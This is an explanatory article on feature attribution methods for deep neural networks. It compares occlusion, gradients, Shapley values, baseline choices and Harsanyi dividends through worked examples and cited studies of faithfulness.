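# Faithful feature attribution in deep neural networks and the division of credit between inputs

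## What does a feature attribution claim about a network?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, that represents that part's share in the output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", each pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores over the photograph as a heat map (also called a saliency map). For a network that reads text, the scores belong to words, and for one that rates loan applications, they belong to columns of a table, such as income or age. People want these scores because a deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic, with up to billions of adjustable weights, and they can't tell from reading the weights why the network gave a particular answer.

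Feature attribution is common in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, with 70.6% of respondents reporting it, across 16 techniques. Yet 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. The sample is small and probably favours people who found explanations useful, but it suggests that producing scores is much easier than saying what would make them right.

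### The model, the input and the output

A trained network f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d parts. Attribution divides a single number among those parts, so f(x) here means one real-valued output. A classifier has an output for every class, so anyone who wants an explanation must first pick a class and then choose between its logit and its probability. The logit is the raw score that the network computes for a class, and the softmax function turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that sum to one. The choice matters because the probability of "bird" can rise when the logit of "plane" falls, even if the logit of "bird" stays the same. An input part can therefore receive a large share of the credit for the probability of "bird" and none for its logit.

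Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit as the standard output in their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do not require the logit in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, but they do require the class to stay fixed when the network is evaluated at other inputs. An explanation of "bird" is then always about the bird score, even at altered inputs that the network would classify as "plane".

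An attribution method takes a network f and an input x and returns an attribution vector a = (a₁, …, a_d), with one score for each part of the input. In most methods, scores are positive for parts that raised the output and negative for parts that lowered it.

### Where the scores come from

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing attribution methods into seven families by their formulas. Most of these methods are based on four ideas.

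- **Gradients.** The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and everything else stays put. Gradient×Input multiplies that rate by xᵢ to turn it into an amount.
- **Masking.** One replaces some inputs with a baseline, a reference value that stands in for "absent", and records how the output moves. The simplest version, single-input occlusion, does this to one input at a time: aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline).
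- **Backward propagation rules.** These start with the output value and pass it back through the network layer by layer, using a fixed rule to divide each neuron's amount among the neurons that feed it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best-known example, and its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer.
- **Local surrogate models.** LIME, the standard method here, runs the network on many altered copies of x, fits a simple linear model to the results with more weight on copies close to x, and takes the coefficients of that model as the scores.

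For a linear model with no constant term, f = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, and Gradient×Input gives wᵢxᵢ, the term that xᵢ adds to the sum. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient describes the function only near x. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 3, but it is flat at x = 3, so the gradient and Gradient×Input are both zero there. This is usually called saturation. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives the same input a score of 1.

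Attribution methods can differ sharply on the same output. Deng and colleagues show heat maps from nine popular methods applied to a single bird photograph, and the maps vary a great deal. A much smaller example shows why more than one of the nine could still be correct.

### Two inputs, one effect

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, let the input be (1, 1), and let the baseline be (0, 0). The function behaves like a lamp wired to two switches in series, which lights only when both are closed. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, which leaves a difference of 1 to attribute to the inputs.

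Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero reduces the output to 0, a loss of 1. Occlusion therefore gives each input a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2, twice the total to be divided. Gradient×Input gives the same scores, because the derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other. If we instead start at the baseline and switch the inputs on one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds the full 1, in either order.

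| Way of scoring | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch on input 1, then input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch on input 2, then input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the two orders | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that has become one of the main attribution methods. Deng and colleagues explain in general terms that occlusion credits each input with the whole of every joint effect it takes part in, while the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the inputs involved.

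If f were x₁ + x₂ instead of the product, every row of the table would show scores of 1 and 1, which sum to the output of 2. So the disagreement comes entirely from the joint effect, and it grows with the number of inputs involved. For a product of ten inputs, all equal to 1, the occlusion scores sum to ten times the output. Occlusion scores can also sum to less than the output. If f is the larger of x₁ and x₂, removing either input from (1, 1) changes nothing, so both scores are zero even though the output is 1.

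The arithmetic in every row is correct. An occlusion score of 1 correctly gives the fall in the output when this input alone is removed, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a share. The score of ½ works as a share because the scores add up, but removing any single input in this example does not change the output by ½. A score is therefore a claim about the network only when paired with the question it answers. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the whole field, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

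### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation that represents the model correctly is, in the standard term, "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The narrower definition suits feature attribution better, since one number per pixel could hardly describe a chain of intermediate steps.

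Neither wording is precise enough to compute with. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most treatments either define faithfulness informally or equate it with the result of a specific test. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, a language model answered fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what their explanations were meant to achieve.

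Jacovi and Goldberg did settle that faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a good answer. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false explanation.

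On this account, human judgement therefore has no place in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Reference answers marked by people fail for a similar reason. If a network recognises garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photograph, a faithful heat map marks the logo, but an annotator who had outlined the truck would count that as an error.

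Studies with clinicians suggest that an explanation can be convincing without being useful. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated various kinds of explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 assessments that measured it. But in the better-controlled studies, heat maps and other attributions rarely improved diagnosis. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The explanations also prompted some changes of mind, 31% of which were wrong. The heat maps may still be faithful, because even a perfectly faithful map of a mistaken model can mislead a reader.

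Stability is a separate property. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, ask that a small change in the input change the explanation by no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the input change. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small disturbances, so a method that returned the same heat map for every input would get a perfect 1. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) had already noted that a constant explanation is stable but lacks fidelity, and Sengupta and colleagues offer their index as a complement to faithfulness.

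A faithful explanation also doesn't have to be stable. Let f again be the larger of x₁ and x₂. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it is (0, 1). The inputs are almost the same and the outputs are identical, yet a correct report of the gradient has to switch from one input to the other. Averaging over the neighbourhood would give roughly (½, ½) at both points, which is stable but doesn't match the gradient at either point. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, although under some assumptions smoothing is guaranteed to increase it. The example also counts against a common premise of faithfulness tests, that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this premise in the literature but did not take a position on its merit.

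They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Why there is no direct check

Deng and colleagues report a consensus that no accepted ground truth for attributions exists, even though a trained network's owner can read every weight and compute f at any input. The same problem arises in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' written explanations of their own answers.

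Attribution is difficult partly because networks have so many inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and there are about 10²³⁶ ways to keep some and mask the rest, so nobody can list how the network responds to all of them. But even a complete list would not settle the division of credit, which is still open for the lamp with two switches although everyone agrees on all four entries in its list. An input's share becomes definite only once someone has decided what counts as absence and how to split a joint effect, so the weights alone do not determine it.

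The remaining checks are indirect. One is to erase the inputs that a heat map scores highest and see whether the output changes. However, Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Another option is to build a task where the relevant region is known beforehand. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) did this with brain scans, including scans with an artificial disease in chosen regions. LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that builds heat maps from a network's internal image features, failed the validation, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, located the regions well. This is good evidence, but knowing where the signal lies in the data does not guarantee that the network uses it.

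### Two cases from practice

Shanklin and colleagues give two typical reasons for wanting faithfulness. A developer needs to find the feature behind an error in order to remove it, and a clinician needs to know whether a diagnosis is based on medical evidence.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used attribution to find a fault in a classifier built on the representations of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The classifier told eight kinds of truck apart with 85.0% accuracy, which did not reveal the problem. The researchers applied BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar by scoring pairs of features, one from each image. For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP gave much of the credit to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. When the researchers tested this finding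 by inserting the logo into every image, accuracy dropped to 80.5%. The scores had identified a specific fault that an experiment could confirm, whereas a heat map that credited the trucks would have led the researchers to look elsewhere. They then tried to repair the fault by removing the internal features of CLIP that respond most strongly to text.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. Kauffmann and colleagues later found a similar fault in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. A classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes,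 on data merged from two collections. But in the more varied collection, which was closer to real conditions, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans to written annotations on both images.

Joint effects make such cases harder to interpret. Suppose that a classifier's COVID-19 score rises only when a scan has both an annotation and a shadow on the lung. Occlusion would give each full credit, and an equal split would give each half. A rule that credits whichever input is added last could give all the credit to the shadow. The heat map would then look medically sound to a doctor, even though the model would fail on scans without annotations.

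## What does it mean to take an input away?

To find out how much a written annotation adds to a network's COVID-19 score, we have to compare the X-ray with a version that lacks the annotation. But the network needs a value for every pixel, so someone has to choose what replaces the annotation. It could be black pixels, a blur of the surrounding area, or the same corner of another patient's scan. Each choice makes a different comparison and can produce a different score.

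An attribution compares an input with a baseline even when nobody has consciously chosen one. In a linear model, the contribution wᵢxᵢ of input i is the change in the output when xᵢ moves from 0 to its actual value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary that zero can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. A man's gender scores 0 if the table codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes this problem, but the baseline person is then half male and half female, which matches no row of the data.

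### Three value functions

A value function v(S) turns the decision into a rule, by fixing what the model outputs when only the inputs in the set S are present. Write x_S for the values of those inputs in the case to be explained, and R for the remaining, absent inputs. Most of the literature uses one of three rules:

- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). The absent inputs take their values from one reference input x′.
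- **Marginal expectation:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The absent inputs take their values from a randomly chosen row of the data, whatever x_S is, and v(S) is the average output over many such rows.
- **Conditional expectation:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average runs only over rows that match x on the inputs in S.

If the weight of a man who is two metres tall is taken away, the marginal version replaces it with the weights of everyone in the data, including people of 45 kilograms. The conditional version uses only the weights of other people who are two metres tall. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Averaging the fixed-baseline version over baselines drawn from the data gives the marginal version.

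People often justify the Shapley value by citing a theorem that it is the only rule satisfying a short list of fairness axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem applies only once the value function v is fixed. Each definition of absence has its own Shapley value, and these values can differ greatly, so in their view the uniqueness theorem means little for explaining models.

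The marginal version doesn't specify whether to fill several missing inputs from the same row of data or from separate rows, and the choice can change how much credit there is to divide. Suppose the two switches of the lamp f = x₁x₂ are always in the same position in the data, on half the time and off half the time. If we fill both gaps from the same row, the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide when the lamp is on. If we fill each gap from a separate row, both switches are on a quarter of the time, so the average output is ¼ and there is ¾ to divide.

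The choice of baseline also determines what the scores explain. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection with a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that credit goes only to things the applicant could change. In a medical example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, the baselines are drawn from older men, so the scores explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men.

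### Credit for an input that the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small linear model to separate the definitions. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that the model ignores x₂ completely. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal, with each value equally common. The case to explain is (1, 1). Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value of x₂:

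score of x₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})].

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing present, v(∅) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Only x₁ present, v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ present, v({2}) | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Both present, v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| **Score of x₂** | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The last two columns differ only because of v({2}). Under the conditional version, if we know that x₂ = 1, we also know that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1 and x₂ gets half of the credit. This doesn't contradict the null-input axiom as game theory states it, because x₂ changes v, even though it never changes f, which is what someone reading the scores is likely to care about.

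The conditional and marginal scores also differ when the two inputs are only partly correlated. If the inputs agree in 90% of rows, v({2}) is 0.9 and the conditional scores are 0.3 and 0.2. If the inputs are unrelated, the conditional scores are 0.5 and 0, the same as the marginal scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the conditional version gave it credit and lowered the scores of the four inputs the model uses, while the marginal version gave it zero credit.

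For a linear model, the marginal score is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the average of input i, so no other property of the data affects it. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that this is no longer true when the output is a probability. The paper analyses a model with two independent, normally distributed inputs, for which the marginal and conditional scores are equal. When both inputs are at their averages, both score zero if the explained output is the log-odds. If the explained output is the probability and the average log-odds are above zero, both scores are positive, and their size depends on how widely the inputs vary.

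### True to the model

The theory behind SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley scores, defined absence by the conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, the software used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is itself the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP by better estimating the conditional expectation were a mistake.

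Their argument is causal. Income and education are related in the world, but changing a model's education input does not change its income input. Measuring an input's effect on the output therefore means setting that input by hand and leaving the others at their usual distribution. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, and here it gives exactly the marginal expectation. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

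Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, where marginal scores came closer than conditional ones to the true contributions. This is weak evidence, since they defined the true contribution as wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the formula for the marginal score.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues offer a more practical test. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional score. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one by one, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The formula again makes this result unsurprising, but the test is relevant to rejected applicants, who could put effort into changing an input that has no effect on the model's prediction if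 they followed the conditional scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that conditional scores can mislead fairness auditors by suggesting that a model uses a forbidden input when it doesn't. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

### True to the data

The marginal version also has a serious problem, because it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with handwritten digits, where the procedure keeps some pixels of one digit and fills in the rest from another. The training data contained no such splices, and nothing constrains the network's output on them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes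 a classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever an image contains many random black pixels. With a black baseline, that tendency could strongly affect the explanation of a real photograph of a dog.

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional scores on a task where they knew the answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the points, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs read the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five inputs. Marginal scores failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional scores failed far less often. Marginal scores failed because splicing together values from different points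 breaks the correlations between inputs and so creates new outliers.

This task favours the conditional version because the detector responds to breaks in the correlations. Still, it shows that marginal scores can be wrong even when the model works perfectly.

A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias, because the network can recover a person's sex from the other columns. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the new network does ignore the sex column, so a score of zero is correct.

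The choice between the marginal and conditional versions seems to depend on whether "what the model does" includes its behaviour on inputs it will never meet. If it does, two networks that agree on all realistic data can still need different explanations, which the marginal version can provide. Otherwise, the difference is irrelevant and the conditional version correctly leaves it out. But the conditional version has the opposite weakness, since its scores can change when the model does not. In the two-input example, the score of x₂ falls from ¼ to 0 if the correlation in the data disappears. This looks like the larger problem for an explanation that is supposed to be faithful to a particular network.

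Sometimes the aim is to learn about the data rather than the network. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. The researchers conclude that the choice between the two kinds of score depends on the purpose, though they also think that most uses of explainable AI call for being true to the model. Even for the genes, marginal scores did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated inputs. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores took six hours to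 compute.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate because a dataset may have few or no rows that match the explained row's values exactly. Very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues. In the extreme case that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, every value in the explained row is unique, so any single input identifies the row and all inputs get equal scores regardless of the model. Frye and colleagues avoid exact matching by training a second network, either to generate plausible values for the absent inputs or to predict v(S) directly. But the explanation then also depends on that network, whose errors are difficult to check.

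Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. They show that changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs then has little effect on the scores. However, someone must also define the boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs.

### Black images and black pixels

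For images, much of the work on baselines concerns Integrated Gradients (IG), a method from 2017 that averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

This solves the saturation problem. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is therefore ⅓, and the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the full change in the output.

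The first factor causes a different problem, because any pixel that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero. The usual baseline is a black image, so IG can't credit black pixels even when they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts get no emphasis. The same article describes a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with an all-zero baseline it would get a score of 0.

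The article compares several replacements, none of them free of problems.

| Baseline image | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One constant colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| The most distant valid image | Contains much information about the original, so it hardly represents absence |
| A blurred copy | Pixels similar to their neighbours may get too little credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the noise by chance and score near zero |
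| Many training images, averaged | Needs more samples before the scores settle |

The last row is Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It computes IG against baselines drawn from the training data and averages the results:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where each sample uses a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1. The scores sum to the output minus the average output over the data. A black pixel can now get credit, since most training images have some other colour in that place. On 18 synthetic benchmarks Expected Gradients beat ordinary IG 17 times, although usually by less than 3%.

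Averaging over baselines doesn't make the intermediate images realistic, since Expected Gradients evaluates the network on blends of two unrelated photographs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates it on dimmer copies of the photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less strange than the mixtures of black and original pixels that the Shapley value requires.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also tested the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Uniform noise and training images did well as baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article does not pick a best baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) later argued that in such tests, the choice of baseline determines which method does best.

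### Replacing a word

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel, so researchers usually replace a word with a padding symbol or another word. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how a sensible replacement can distort the result. A version of BERT, a language model from 2018, classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Researchers can measure the contribution of "plot" by comparing sentences that contain it with sentences that have another word in its place. In one such pair, where "brief" also replaced "confusing", the model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" 51%. The word "practice" itself pushes the output towards negative, so the comparison measures the effect of the substitute as well as the effect of removing "plot".

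Lu's remedy gives more weight to uninformative substitutes. The method measures how uncertain the model's prediction is given only the substitute, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the output for the sentence without the original word by that number. On BERT, the weighted scores did better than the unweighted ones on all five datasets tested, whether the substitutes came from random sentences or from a context-aware language model. The tests removed words by padding, so their definition of absence differed from the method's. The multiplication also shrinks the output instead of just reweighting an average, so the scores may no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to divide.

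### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work tries to make the choice of baseline matter less. *FRInGe* (2026) groups the existing remedies into averaging over baselines, constructing sets of them, and weighting the candidates. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) belongs to the last group. It criticises Expected Gradients for treating all baselines as equally relevant and gives each a weight that depends on the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) objects mainly to how much computation Expected Gradients needs and aims for similar robustness with less.

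*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path instead, and gives unusually clear figures on how much the baseline matters. The experiment used three baselines to explain a standard image classifier's output on 500 photographs, and graded the resulting scores with DiffID, a test in which higher is better.

| Method | All-zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
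|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG, a rival method | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary IG, changing the baseline nearly doubles the result. Spectral IG varies much less and has the highest average. But each method does best with a different baseline, and the all-zero image is the worst for IG and the best for Spectral IG. It therefore seems unlikely that any single baseline is best for images regardless of the method.

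*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) questions the original advice for IG, which was to choose a baseline on which the network's output is neutral. That makes sense for a classifier, but an object detector also outputs the coordinates of a box, and a black image doesn't produce neutral coordinates. The paper's revised rules place no condition on the baseline's output. The scores still sum to the difference between the network's outputs on the input and the baseline, but for a detector this is the difference from one particular box, which may not be a comparison anyone needs.

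A neutral baseline may not exist for weather and climate models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) regards a stated baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but finds the idea of a "null" state of the atmosphere ambiguous. The atmosphere may never reach its average state. Depending on the purpose, a forecaster could instead compare today's state with the usual conditions for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same model.

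## How can a prediction be split into separate and joint effects?

After choosing a value function v, we can in principle list the network's output for every set of present inputs. Game theory has a standard way to turn this list into separate and joint effects, using quantities called Harsanyi dividends. John Harsanyi introduced them in 1963 to study bargaining between groups of players.

### Inclusion and exclusion

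The dividend of a set S, written H(S), is the part of the output that appears only when every input in S is present. For a single input it is the change from the baseline, v({i}) − v(∅), and this is the input's independent effect. For a pair, we subtract what each input does alone:

H({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

The last term has a plus sign because the two subtractions remove v(∅) twice. The same bookkeeping works for a set of any size:

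H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, also called the order of the effect.

In the lamp with two switches, each switch has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1. If f is instead the larger of x₁ and x₂, again with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), each input has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1. A negative dividend like this one indicates redundancy. Either input alone could produce the whole output, and the −1 corrects for counting it twice.

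The dividends of all non-empty subsets of T, plus v(∅), add up to v(T). Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, treat this as a guarantee of faithfulness, because the dividends reproduce the network's output on every masked copy of the input. For a network trained on census data, the dividends had a mean squared error below 10⁻¹¹, while Shapley values, used as if they were separate effects, had an error of 55.6.

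With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible sets, each with its own dividend, so the dividends can reproduce any list of outputs, even random numbers. By comparison, there are only d Shapley values. Exact reconstruction shows that the split loses nothing, but the split is informative about a network only if far fewer than 2ᵈ dividends are enough to reproduce its outputs.

### The study room

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, illustrate the split with a made-up scene classifier. Its score for "study room" is

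f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each input is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. Let all three objects be present, and let the baseline be an empty room.

| Objects present | Output v(S) | Dividend H(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (baseline) |
| Book | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Desk | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Book, desk | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Book, lamp | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
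| Desk, lamp | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Book, desk, lamp | 5 | 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2 |

The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. These dividends sum to 5, the full output. The calculation uses only the eight outputs, so it would give the same answer if the formula were hidden inside a network. It doesn't determine the lamp's share of the 2, which depends on the attribution method's allocation weights.

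The dividends also depend on the baseline, so an effect is independent only relative to what the baseline contains. If the comparison room already contains a lamp, the lamp makes no difference, and the interaction effect of 2 is between the book and the desk. If the comparison room also contains a desk, no interaction effect remains, and the book's independent effect is 5.

### The same split from a Taylor expansion

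Deng and colleagues reach the dividends by a second route, through calculus. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of powers of the distance from some starting point, here the baseline x′. Each term has the form

I(κ) = c(κ) · (x₁ − x′₁)^κ₁ · … · (x_d − x′_d)^κ_d.

The whole numbers κ₁, …, κ_d are the degrees of the inputs in that term. The coefficient c(κ) is the partial derivative of f, taken κᵢ times with respect to each xᵢ and evaluated at the baseline, divided by κ₁!·…·κ_d!.

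The next step is to group the terms by the inputs they contain, meaning those with a degree above zero. Terms such as (x₁ − x′₁) and (x₁ − x′₁)³ contain only the first input, so they belong to its independent effect. Every term that contains exactly the inputs in S belongs to the interaction effect of S, whatever their degrees. Deng and colleagues prove that the sum of each group equals the dividend of the same set.

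Masking input i sets xᵢ to x′ᵢ, which multiplies every term containing input i by zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. The output on a masked copy is therefore the baseline output plus the sum of the groups whose inputs are all present. Only the dividends satisfy this equation for every masked copy, so the groups must equal the dividends. This proof assumes a fixed baseline. It extends to an average over baselines, but not to the conditional expectation, where the replacement values depend on which inputs are present.

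For the study room, the expansion at the empty room has only two terms, 3·book and 2·desk·lamp·book, which match the table.

The Taylor terms add information about degree. Take the functions x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Each function equals 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so their dividends are identical. But their Taylor terms have degrees (2, 1) and (1, 2). Integrated Gradients uses these degrees to divide a joint effect, while the Shapley value does not.

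### What the expansion requires

Calculating the dividends requires only outputs, whereas the Taylor expansion requires derivatives of every order at the baseline. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This creates kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks that instead use softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

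The substitution can fail even for a single unit. Let f be the ReLU of x₁ + x₂ − 1, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so, as in the lamp example, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the pair. But f is flat around the baseline, so every derivative and every Taylor term there is zero. The whole output is therefore in the remainder, the part that the expansion leaves out.

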